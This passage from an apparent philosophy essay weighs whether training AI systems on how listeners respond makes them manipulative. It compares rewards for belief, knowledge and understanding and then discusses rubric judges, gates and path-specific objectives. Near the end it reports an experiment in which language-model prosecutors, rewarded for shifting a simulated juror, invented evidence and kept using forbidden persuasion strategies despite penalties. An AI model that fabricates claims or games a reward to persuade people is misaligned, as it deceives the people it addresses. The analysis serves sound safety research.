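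Understanding is the most closely tied to reasons. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a father tells his child that faulty wiring burned their house down. The child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, having no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills (2009) describes what is missing as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, put the explanation into their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case. The listener who received message C, the honest explanation, could do this for a second bridge with a different kind of crack.

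Many philosophers conclude that one person cannot give another understanding just by telling them something, because understanding is an ability and a statement passes on only a claim. If I tell you that the crack supports the conclusion, you can take my word for that too, but you will then have two beliefs on trust and still not grasp how they connect. Another sentence about the connection only gives you a third. Linda Zagzebski holds that a teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which students come to understand for themselves, much as Socrates does with his questions. Kenneth Boyd (2017) argues that being told is sometimes enough, because some connections are so easy to grasp. For example, a person who hears that the match was moved to tomorrow because of the rain needs no further explanation. But such a listener already had the ability to grasp the connection, so these exceptions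 do little to weaken the tie between understanding and reasons.

| Target | Message B: false ratio | Message E: inspector's verdict | Message C: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | reaches it | reaches it | reaches it |
| Knowledge that the bridge probably needs repair | disputed | reaches it | reaches it |
| Understanding why | does not reach it | does not reach it | can reach it |

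The constitutive argument therefore does not defend an accuracy reward. It partly defends a knowledge reward, and it is strongest for an understanding reward, where a system that met its target would also satisfy Klenk's demand that an influencer choose methods that reveal reasons.

### What happens on the way to understanding

A target of this kind constrains the listener's final state but not every step that leads to it. Suppose a system first sends message D, the frightening story of the family on the collapsed bridge, and then message C, the explanation. The fright makes the listener read the explanation with unusual care, and the listener understands it perfectly. If the two messages together produce more understanding than C alone, the system will learn to send both.

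Psychologists have a good idea of what makes people think harder about a message. McKenna describes the *elaboration likelihood model*, which predicts how people process a message from how motivated and likely they are to assess its merits. People think harder when an issue seems personally important and when they expect to have to justify their view. A system rewarded for a listener's understanding therefore has an incentive to exaggerate how much the bridge matters to that person, or to claim falsely that a neighbor will want to discuss it.

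The message need not contain the reasons. In one of McKenna's examples, a speaker gives someone arguments for higher taxes, and the listener ignores them but then does some research and finds different arguments that are convincing. Under Mitchell and Douglas's definition, the speaker has not rationally persuaded anyone. But the listener may well understand the case for higher taxes, so a system scored on the listener's understanding would receive its reward. Such a system could also be rewarded for an outrageous falsehood that sent people to check the facts. The constitutive argument therefore shows only that the system selects for leading people to reasons, which it can do without giving any.

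One remedy is to score the system on everything the listener comes to believe. A false belief about the neighbor would then reduce the score the system gained on the bridge. This would deal with lies if the penalty were large enough, but it would not deal with fear, since a listener can be frightened without believing anything false.

A defender can also say that some non-rational steps are innocent. Schoolteachers use explosions to excite curiosity, and nobody thinks the chemistry lesson that follows is manipulative. McKenna discusses the legal scholar Dan Kahan's proposal to present climate change to conservative audiences as an opening for business and new technology. McKenna thinks that a listener who comes around in this way has been rational, because the framing removed an obstacle to considering the evidence, and the evidence then changed the listener's mind. This is plausible, but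 it defends the framing as a step that lets the listener respond to reasons, which is a judgment about the step itself. The same defense is not available for the lie about the neighbor, although the lie might lead to just as much understanding.

### Choosing the question and the reasons

A speaker who uses only good reasons still decides which ones to use. McKenna gives the example of a historian who claims to present the plain facts but picks those that flatter a favorite figure. *A Too Intimate Internet* (Mitchell, 2024) describes a politician who does this on a large scale. He has sound, evidence-based arguments for all his policies and tells no lies, but he uses data on voters to show each person only the arguments most likely to convince them.

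Mitchell thinks that the candidate still misleads people. His argument relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that conversation works because people assume that speakers follow certain maxims, one of which is to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires. The voters assume that the candidate is following this maxim, so they conclude that he would have mentioned anything else he cared about. This gives them a false picture of what he stands for. Mitchell rejects the excuse that a campaign has to be brief, because the voters see as many messages as they would have otherwise. The campaign repeats a few arguments to each voter instead of covering them all.

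In this example, every voter may believe for good reasons that a particular policy is good, and may even understand that it is. The constitutive argument applies to each of these beliefs separately, so voters can still be mistaken about something else, such as whether to support the candidate.

The obvious reply is to choose a broader target. If the system must give voters an understanding of the *election*, it fails when it leaves out the candidate's unpopular policies. An epistemic target has an advantage here over a commitment to rational persuasion alone. Mitchell and Douglas describe a woman who wants a man to believe, wrongly, that the corner shop is open. She tells him only truths, such as the opening hours on the sign and the fact that it is a weekday. He reasons well from them, so she has rationally persuaded him of a falsehood. She would earn nothing under a reward for knowledge,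 because nobody can know what is false.

But a target cannot be broad enough to cover everything. Someone has to decide that residents should understand the bridge rather than the tunnel, which may be in worse condition, or the school budget that will pay for the repairs. Residents could understand the case for the bridge perfectly and still vote for the wrong project. Choosing the topic is a real power, but textbook writers and newspaper editors have it just as much, so it gives no special reason to object to training on listener effects. Grice's account suggests a partial remedy, since a speaker can openly opt out of a maxim. If a system announced that it was covering only the bridge, it would not lead anyone to assume that it had mentioned everything important.

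### When good reasons are unwelcome

A speaker can also wrong a listener with nothing but good reasons, honestly given and fully understood. George Tsai's "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014) gives the best-known case. Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programs in philosophy, and her father, Peter, is convinced she should choose law. She has another month to decide, but he immediately presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials, and is open about his purpose. Tsai thinks Peter treats her paternalistically because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh the evidence about her own good, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes before she has had a chance to work through the question herself.

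McKenna thinks cases like this show a tension between what persuaders want, which is often a rational change of mind, and the ethical limits on how they may pursue it. His own example is a doctor who presses a patient with a chronic condition to use an assistive device. The arguments are good and the patient would be rational to accept them, but the doctor also controls which treatments the patient can have and knows little about how the device would fit into the patient's life. McKenna thinks it is a mistake to infer that the doctor did nothing wrong because the patient's response would be rational. The constitutive argument encourages this mistake, because it shows that a listener who understands has responded to reasons but not that anyone was entitled to bring about that response.

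Changing the goal to understanding may make it easier to complain of *epistemic paternalism*, which is, roughly, interfering in other people's inquiries for their own epistemic benefit. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic in this sense. A system that rewards agreement usually serves whoever chose the conclusion, so its listeners can complain of being used. A system that rewards understanding is meant to benefit the listener's mind, which is also an epistemic paternalist's aim.

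Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make influence wrong, at least in the absence of a justification: it interferes with a person's autonomy, induces a mistake, treats the person as less than an equal, causes harm, or comes from someone who lacks the standing to exert it. If a system really met a target of understanding, that would do a great deal to prevent mistakes but much less to address the other four features. In one of their examples, a woman has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. An acquaintance offers unsolicited arguments that she would find convincing. The arguments may be excellent, but it is not the acquaintance's place to press them, and being convinced so early may prevent the woman from making up her own mind.

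Galley defends rational persuasion against most of these charges. He holds that persuasion by definition requires the persuader to expect the listener to appreciate *why* the reasons support the conclusion. His example is a mother who gives her daughter a large amount of evidence for veganism. She wants her daughter to share her belief that consuming animal products is always wrong, and does not much care whether the daughter understands why the evidence supports it. Galley says the mother is inviting *blunt deference*, in which the daughter adopts a belief on opaque evidence, and so is not persuading her. This is the constitutive argument again, but applied to persuasion itself instead of to the result of persuasion.

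Galley also argues that Tsai's three conditions come in degrees. Nobody tries to correct a person they trust completely on the matter, so all persuasion involves some distrust. Peter goes wrong because he brings so much evidence so soon, and because he will not let Claire persuade *him*. A father who mentioned one article she might have missed, and listened to her answer, would do nothing wrong.

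It can also be insulting *not* to offer reasons. Galley imagines a professor who talks to a pregnant waitress on his way to give a lecture about vaccines. She tells him that she will refuse all vaccines for her child, and he says nothing because he thinks she can't follow the evidence he is about to present to his audience. Galley considers this paternalistic. In the bridge case, his view gives a reason to aim for understanding rather than accuracy. Whoever sends message B has given up on the listener's ability to weigh evidence and supplied a false figure to compensate. The sender of message C relies on that ability and improves it.

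Galley criticizes a persuader who expects the listener to appreciate reasons but will not hear any in return. Such a person has an "authoritative air" and fails to show what the philosopher Colin Marshall calls rationality respect, which requires being open to learning from the people we argue with. A system rewarded for its listeners' understanding is in a similar position, and Habermas would have made the same complaint. To train it, someone must decide in advance what listeners should understand. If a listener raises a sound objection to that decision and is not talked out of it, training counts the exchange as a failure and changes the system to fail less often. A developer could let good objections change what listeners are expected to understand, but then a person or program would have to judge the objections, because measuring the listener would not be enough.

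How much this matters depends on the subject. Galley's criticism concerns beliefs about morality, family or career that shape who a person is, and he accepts an authoritative tone from people with real expertise, such as scientists. An inspector who explains cracks does not have to treat every resident's theory as a serious alternative to the engineering explanation. Claire's choice between law and philosophy is different, because nobody has the correct answer to train a system on.

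Consent may matter as well. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, agrees that giving reasons can be objectionable but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the other person's will. On that view, a resident who asks why the bridge is closed can't object to being given the best available explanation, but a driver who asked only for another route might, even after coming to understand the cracks.

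## The reply that giving reasons is itself a way of causing belief

The constitutive argument works only for targets closely tied to reasons, such as understanding. A bolder reply rejects the objector's third premise for every target. On this view, whether persuasion is legitimate depends on how the message changes the listener's mind, not on whether the sender chose it for its effect. If residents conclude that a bridge needs repair because they grasp what a crack in it shows, the sender has reasoned with them, even if the sender chose the message because it would work.

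If this reply succeeds, it also clears a belief-shift system of the objection whenever that system happens to send the honest explanation, message C. The designer's choice of goal would then matter only because some goals produce good routes to belief more often than others.

### Reasons as causes

The reply assumes that reasons can cause things. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons for action could not be causes. On their view, Gilbert's decision to propose to Gertrude could not have caused him to kneel. Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), did more than any other article to overturn this consensus.

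People often have more than one reason for what they do. Suppose you are poisoning Charles, both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the act, but perhaps only one moved you, and you could be wrong about which. So having a reason while doing something is different from doing it *because* of that reason, and Davidson thought the best account of this "because" was causal. Some of his opponents said that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised an arm was signaling a turn. Davidson agreed that this helps us understand the action. But the driver might have known he ought to signal and raised his arm only to wave to a friend, and we cannot tell from the pattern alone which he did.

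In a later essay, *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson applies the same analysis to beliefs. When someone believes something for a reason, the reason both supports the belief and causes it. In wishful thinking, a wish causes the belief without supporting it. Davidson's example is a young man who believes he has a well-turned calf only because he would like to have one. His wish gives him a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Message D, the frightening anecdote, works in much the same way, with fear in place of the wish.

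Davidson also describes a cause that begins in someone else's mind. In his example, he grows a beautiful flower because he wants you to come into his garden, and you walk in because you long to see it. His wish caused you to enter, but it was not your reason for entering, and you may not have known about it. Nothing about this is irrational. Similarly, a sender's goal explains why a message about a crack in a bridge arrived, while the crack explains why the listener believes the bridge needs repair. The sender chose the message for its effect, and the listener still believes it for good reasons. The contrast between reasons as justifiers and reasons as levers is therefore misleading, because a justifier has to cause belief to change anyone's mind.

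Davidson's account became dominant, though it still has opponents. In *A cause for concern*, Hutto (1999) argues that treating reasons as causes does nothing to explain how we determine which reasons we act for. The reply can hold despite this criticism, since it depends only on the claim that a message can cause a belief that the listener then holds for good reasons, as happens when someone changes their mind after hearing evidence.

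Davidson's answer to a different worry raises a more serious difficulty. The philosopher A. I. Melden feared that if desires cause our actions, we are helpless victims of what happens inside us. Davidson replied that a cause need not be somebody doing something to us, and that the causes of free actions are the person's own states of mind. This is less reassuring for the listener in optimized persuasion, because somebody did start the causal chain. An objector can accept everything Davidson says about causes and still complain about who arranged them. But the gardener also arranged a cause, and he seems to have done his visitor no wrong, though he would have if he had planted the flower at the edge of a concealed pit.

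### Nudges that give reasons

Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges do not bypass our reasoning. Critics of nudges say that they do, and many defenders agree but think this is unavoidable. Levy counts a mechanism as reasoning if its proper function is to respond to considerations according to their real force, even if it does so quickly and unconsciously. He thinks that nudges typically address mechanisms of this kind, and that automatic pension enrollment, for example, can amount to a recommendation. If he is right, refusing to nudge people may threaten their autonomy by withholding good reasons from them.

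Ballot order is an awkward case for Levy, because candidates at the top of a ballot paper have a small advantage. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, one estimate puts "donkey voters", who simply number the list from top to bottom, at 0.7 percent. Since the order depends on the alphabet or a lottery, it is no guide to quality. Levy accepts that a candidate's position is not a good reason, but he argues that the mechanism behind the effect could still have been made for responding to reasons, just as a smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is still a device for detecting fires.

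This is a fair point about mechanisms, but it makes them a poor test of legitimacy. Message B, the false report of 16 to 1, also works through the listener's ability to weigh evidence. An acceptable way of causing belief must therefore start from a real reason and work through a mechanism that responds to reasons.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy discusses a more demanding kind of influence, the *nudge to reason*, which changes minds by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is choosing a source or news channel so that unwelcome evidence does not make the audience cling harder to its old opinion. Evidence proves the same thing whoever reports it, so critics may say that choosing the reporter to suit the audience exploits something non-rational. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017)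 answered that Keeling had established at most that they *may* threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. That answer fits the view that only the route to a belief matters, because it focuses on how a nudge works in each case rather than on the fact that someone selected it.

Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, describes nudging in the more usual way, as steering people without giving them reasons. He thinks that people who do not respond to evidence can be nudged into true beliefs. Rewarding a system for accurate belief would not favor nudges to reason over Grundmann's kind, but a defender of good routes to belief would approve only of nudges to reason.

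### Teachers, authors and advocates

The objection proves too much if it treats choosing words for their effect as always illegitimate, because teachers, authors and lawyers do this too. A teacher who explains fractions with slices of pizza and sees blank faces tries a number line the next year. An author shows friends a draft and rewrites the chapter that confused them. A defense lawyer with nine arguments presents the three that the jury will find most convincing. They all choose a message by the response they expect or have seen, much as the training loop does, only more slowly.

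The lawyer is the least helpful of these examples to a defender of optimized persuasion. She argues for a conclusion fixed in advance, and people tolerate this partly because another lawyer will answer her and the jury knows that both are paid to win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy forbid appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept and to emotions the persuader does not share. A lawyer who privately doubts her client's story would often break these rules. The teacher and the author are better comparisons, especially for a system that aims at understanding.

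An objector can reply that the teacher judges explanations by their truth as well as their effect. She will not use one she knows to be false merely because the class responds well to it. (Teachers do simplify, but a good one means to correct the inaccuracy in a later lesson.) This commitment to truth makes a practical difference, since selecting only for persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

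The objector can add that a teacher is open to reasons herself. A student can ask why dividing by a half makes a number bigger, and the teacher may discover while answering that her explanation was muddled. If the student asks why he should believe something, the teacher will offer evidence rather than point out that it convinced last year's class. A language model can also answer questions and withdraw claims, but its training may have penalized it for withdrawing them.

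These are good replies, but they give up part of the original objection by conceding that selection for effect is not wrong in itself. They place the fault in what an objective based on effects on listeners leaves out. A developer can then try to supply what is missing by discarding false drafts before ranking the rest and by rewarding the model for giving way to sound objections. An objector may insist that no program can really hold itself to the truth, however it behaves. That may be right, but it is an argument about what programs are and would apply equally to a program that had never been trained on its effects.

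### When a reason causes a belief in the wrong way

The view that only the route matters needs some way to tell good routes from bad ones. The route can still be bad when a reason both supports a belief and causes it. Davidson gives the best-known illustration in "Freedom to Act" (1973), where a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber would like to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He had a reason to let go, and having it caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

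In another example, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill. He misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that a killing is intentional only if events roughly follow the course the killer had reasoned out, from the trigger to the bullet to the wound. Davidson was unsure whether this solved the pig case, and he thought it could not help with the climber, because there the causal chain goes wrong inside the mind. He despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

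Message C could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the listener follows the explanation and sees that the bridge probably needs repair, but finds this so alarming that they lose track of the argument and go on believing the conclusion out of dread. The listener first formed the belief by understanding how the crack supports it, but no longer believes it for that reason. The test for a reason-responsive belief often detects such a case, since the dread may persist after the listener learns that the crack was only a shadow. But the news might also calm the listener at once, and then the belief would change with the evidence even though dread had been sustaining it.

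This does not refute the view that the route is what matters. People recognize clear cases without a definition, and Davidson continued to think that reasons cause actions. But it does make the view less useful to developers. They can use it to judge how a particular listener was persuaded, but nobody has a general description of the right route that they could turn into a training goal.

A defender of good routes also looks at what actually happened, while Klenk's two conditions for avoiding manipulation concern what *would* have happened with other methods. A thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt seems to favor the defender. Black has equipment that can control Jones's brain and is ready to use it if Jones does not do what Black wants. Jones does it of his own accord, so Black never intervenes. Gorin says that Black has not manipulated Jones. By the same reasoning, a system that sent only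 the explanation has not frightened anyone, even if it would have sent the frightening anecdote had the explanation failed. But the system did send a message, whereas Black did nothing to Jones. And even if Jones acted freely, it does not follow that Black behaved acceptably.

### Manipulation by good reasons

Gorin's main argument is a more direct challenge, because it concerns listeners who reason perfectly well. He opposes the common view that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. He considers several things that this could mean, each time describing a manipulator who does not fit:

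- *The manipulator does not engage the capacities at all.* Jones, a candidate who doubts that God exists, quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. He relies on their ability to draw that inference.
- *The manipulator actively interferes with them.* Dr. Rasmussin has decided not to give a 90-year-old patient a treatment that he considers futile. To avoid hurting her, he tells her truthfully that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90 percent do, and she turns it down. He exploited a bias that she already had.
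- *The manipulator stops them from serving the person's own aims and values.* Jacques believes that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques is persuaded and kills himself, as his own beliefs implied that he should.
- *The manipulator stops them from guiding the person toward what there really is reason to do.* Here Gorin has two counterexamples, which he calls Trust Me and Global Warming.

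In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your confidence, they spend that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true statements that you can easily check. They then have to leave the country and never tell the lie. In Global Warming, Candidate Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases but knows she would lose if she campaigned on it. She learns from polling experts which policies are popular, argues persuasively for those, wins, and starts cutting emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also correct. Green is nearly the reverse of Klenk's politician, who argued for environmental policies without caring about them.

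Gorin thinks that both are manipulators, even though their listeners responded properly to good reasons. He adds to Mills's remark about levers that a good reason can work as well as a bad one. A manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

These cases show that a persuader can use a good route and still be guilty. But, like the case of Klenk's politician, they do not show that the guilt comes from selection for effect, because the would-be liar and Green both conceal plans that their listeners would want to know about. A new doctor who gives careful advice to win her patients' trust, with no further scheme, is not manipulating them. James also conceals his motive, and he wants his cousin dead, which is enough to condemn him however good his arguments are.

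Massimo Renzo's definition of manipulation, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why people may disagree about Green. For Renzo, to manipulate people is to interfere intentionally with their efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Message C does the opposite. Green helped voters respond to the reasons for her popular policies but hindered them from responding to reasons for or against electing her. The encyclopedia raises the worry that definitions of this type do not settle which reasons count.

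The cases do show that someone can use a series of honest exchanges for a bad purpose. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes a similar danger, that people can reason well when they are nudged while the designers rely on that reasoning to lead them toward the designers' own ends. A construction firm might run a system that explained cracks honestly for years so that residents would believe it when it exaggerated the cost of a repair. Every explanation could earn full marks for producing understanding. Changing the system's objective from agreement to understanding would improve the explanations without affecting the firm's plan.

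### What an invitation authorizes

A student who enrolls in a statistics course has asked to have her mind changed, unlike Green's voters. If her teacher picks the explanation most likely to make her understand, he is doing what she came for, and she would have grounds to complain if he kept using one that nobody could follow. Because she has authorized that goal, it is hard to see how choosing explanations to achieve it fails to treat her as someone to reason with. A voter whom a campaign approaches has not authorized it to change her mind, even if, as the campaign may say, everyone in a democracy expects to hear from candidates.

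Authorization does not depend on the type of objective. A nervous flyer may ask a therapist to convince him that planes are safe. This is a belief-shift objective because it fixes the conclusion in advance, but his request makes it acceptable. (He presumably wants to be convinced only if planes are in fact safe, so his authorization depends on the conclusion being true.) A stranger on a train who sets out to improve your grasp of statistics has an epistemic objective, but you did not invite the lesson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, pressing unwelcome arguments on someone can be excessive without seeming manipulative. Changing the objective is therefore no substitute for an invitation, which may do more to answer the objection.

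An invitation can also cover methods other than giving reasons. The encyclopedia suggests that some manipulation is not wrong at all, such as playing on the audience's emotions in a drama or misleading an opponent in a game. A student likewise accepts some things from a teacher that she would resent from a stranger, such as surprise tests or arguments for an absurd position to see whether anyone objects.

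But authorizing a target does not authorize every means of reaching it. The statistics student has not agreed to lies about her chances of failing, or to a search of her private messages for anxieties that would make her study harder, even if these would improve her understanding. When she enrolls with a human teacher, she has a fair idea of the likely methods, but she may have to give a trained system permission before anyone knows which methods it will learn. Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher the encyclopedia also discusses, counts an influence as closer to manipulation the more it differs from what we would expect in the situation. On that view, an old method of teaching has an advantage over a new one that works equally well.

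Philosophers widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, so a company could not rely on an invitation obtained through manipulative advertising. The encyclopedia imagines a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers and makes her better at reflecting on her own life. She may be glad of it afterward, and some philosophers would say the teacher did nothing wrong because he increased her autonomy. But her later gratitude is not prior permission, and her decision to enroll cannot authorize the manipulation that led to it.

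A listener who knows that she underreacts to evidence might authorize messages like B by asking a system to report whatever figure will bring her to the right answer, much as some people set a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late. But this policy works only while she forgets about it. If she remembers it when the system reports 16 to 1, she works out that the true figure is 4 to 1, underreacts to that, and ends up at 0.67 instead of 0.80. With message C, she can know exactly why the system chose the explanation and still find it convincing.

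## Rewarding the argument instead of its effect

Instead of changing the desired effect, a developer could reward the qualities that make message C, the honest explanation, acceptable, such as truth and sound argument. The developer could then either stop measuring the listener's response or count it only when the message meets those standards.

Aristotle judged speakers in roughly this way. In the *Rhetoric* (1355b), he writes that the function of rhetoric is to find the available means of persuasion in each case, rather than to persuade. He compares it with medicine, since a doctor can treat an incurable patient well. Likewise, a lawyer who finds every good argument for a client has practiced the art well even if the jury convicts.

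This standard allows speakers to use more than reasons. Aristotle's means of persuasion include the speaker's character and the audience's emotions, although he complains that moving jurors to anger or pity is like bending a ruler before using it (1354a). He also says that what is persuasive is always persuasive to somebody (1356b), so a speaker looking for means of persuasion has to think about listeners. But he separates the quality of a speech from its success on a given occasion, and a developer who accepts that distinction has to score the speech by something other than whether it persuaded its audience.

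### Judges, gates and blocked paths

The simplest design replaces the listener in the training loop with a judge, usually a second language model, which grades each message against a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which each prompt has its own weighted criteria and the judge decides whether the message meets each one. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

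Suppose we score a message about the bridge on whether it makes only true factual claims (2 points), sticks to what bears on this bridge (1 point) and claims no more than the evidence supports (2 points). A (the plain report) and C both score 5 out of 5. B (the false ratio) scores 1 because it earns only the point for relevance. D (the frightening anecdote) scores 2 if the story is true, because it earns only the points for truth.

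Because A and C tie, the system gets no extra reward for including C's explanation. A developer could add a criterion for the explanation, but only after discovering that listeners need it. Training on listeners' responses would reward the explanation without the developer having to discover this first.

A developer who wants to keep that advantage can add a gate, in which a judge checks each draft for forbidden means, such as falsehoods and threats, before the listener sees it. Drafts that fail get no reward, and the rest go to the listener and are rewarded for their effect. Some methods of training AI tutors use gates like this. A gate limits the means of persuasion, but training still selects for effect, so Habermas would still call the system oriented to success. If the reward is for belief shift, the system will also keep arguing for its conclusion when the conclusion is false, using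 whatever true and relevant points it can find.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) oppose choosing a better effect to reward. They consider a system that recommends articles and can earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Specifying which tastes users ought to have would be an unenviable job, and they would rather remove the system's incentive to influence tastes than give it an incentive to instill the right ones.

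They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method has four steps:

1. The designer draws a diagram with arrows from the system's action to the things it affects, and from those things to the reward.
2. The designer marks the delicate parts. If a path of arrows runs from the action through a delicate part to the reward, the system can have an incentive to control that part.
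3. The designer chooses a default action, such as what a trusted system would do, and estimates the state in which it would leave the delicate part.
4. Training scores every action as if the delicate part were in that default state, and lets everything else respond to the action as usual.

In the simplest demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. A shortcut would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the shortcut. The agent responds to the delicate state, here the person's position, but has no incentive to change it.

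Rewarding the argument instead of its effect bears on whether a program can manipulate anyone without intentions. Under the formal definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. By that definition, a system trained with the path through the listener's change of mind blocked does not intend to change the listener's mind, even if it does so.

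The method cannot train a system whose only reward is the listener's belief. If the designer treated that belief as delicate, every message would earn the same score. The designer could take the reward from somewhere else, such as a judge's grade, or could treat only the listener's *fear* as delicate and score each message by the belief it would have produced in a calm listener. This is how the designs would score the four messages:

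| Message | Judge's grade | Belief shift behind a gate | Belief shift with fear held at its default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain report | 1.0 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| B: false 16 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.30 |
| C: explanation | 1.0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| D: frightening anecdote | 0.4 | 0 | close to 0 |

Holding fear constant removes D's advantage but does not affect B, because the false ratio does not work through fear. The last column would also be very hard to calculate for a real person, because the designer would need a diagram of how fear, trust and evidence combine to produce a belief, and some way to observe them. Farquhar and colleagues list both as difficulties, along with the ethical decision about what to treat as delicate.

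Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't remove its influence either. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on simulated readers, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the change in readers' tastes without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but their tastes kept changing, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method makes a system safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad.

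### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues reported the most detailed test of limits on means, an experiment with simulated prosecutors. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913, each with a list of the evidence. They kept 100 trials for testing and trained on the rest. The prosecutor was a small language model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, with about 4 or 8 billion parameters. The juror was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The prosecutor made three arguments in each trial, and after each one the juror replied and reported a probability of guilt. That probability started at 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one.

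The reward was the shift in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for using the correct format. After 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The largest possible shift was 0.9, because the belief started at 0.1. Meanwhile, the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about the theft of a sailor's bag of clothes, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note that did not exist and surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

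The set-up probably made lying more effective than it would be with people. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever he revealed was true. The juror could not see the evidence list, and no defense lawyer replied. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated jurors may not respond as people do. But the trained models also made more things up outside the courtroom, when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

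Honest arguments also earned reward. The researchers classified 8,800 games by which of 42 persuasion strategies the prosecutor had used, then measured each strategy's association with the juror's final belief, allowing for differences between cases, prompts and models. False information, misrepresentation of real evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive associations. Appeals to logic were also associated with larger shifts. These are correlations, but they fit the objector's second premise as Sober's distinction refined it. The reward favored both good reasons and inventions insofar as they moved this juror.

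Wei and colleagues then tried to restrict the strategies the prosecutors used. They defined 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones in the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they also fine-tuned some models on 614 games without any forbidden strategy, played either by the same model or by the more capable GPT-5.4-mini. Finally, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that an auditing model found in a game.

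| Limits on the prosecutor | When measured | Change in forbidden strategies, 4B | Change in forbidden strategies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and its own clean games | before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | after 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
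| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty | after 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

Despite earlier guidance and demonstrations, the models quickly went back to forbidden strategies once the penalty was gone and training rewarded only belief shift. A model's written reasoning sometimes correctly identified the forbidden strategies, and its argument then used them. Training the models to recognize their own fabrications did not help much either. They became almost perfect at it but used nearly as many forbidden strategies as before.

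The penalty reduced the prosecutors' gains in persuasiveness. With guidance and the penalty, their belief shift grew by 27.3 percent for the 4B model and 26.0 percent for the 8B model, whereas the unrestricted reward had raised the 4B model's by about three quarters. Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini restored part of the lost gain, especially for the 8B model, which improved by 48.5 percent.

A penalty is also weaker than a gate. A forbidden strategy still increased the prosecutor's net reward if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. And because the auditor recorded only whether a strategy occurred in a game, a prosecutor who had invented one witness could invent five more without further penalty. A strict gate would close both loopholes. But a model that breaks some rule in almost every early game would then receive very little reward, and would have little to learn from.

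The results depend on which strategies the researchers permitted. These include time pressure, appeals to fear and guilt, and small cues that work unconsciously. Message D could also be permitted, as long as the speaker did not present the story as evidence in the case.

### The judge as a listener

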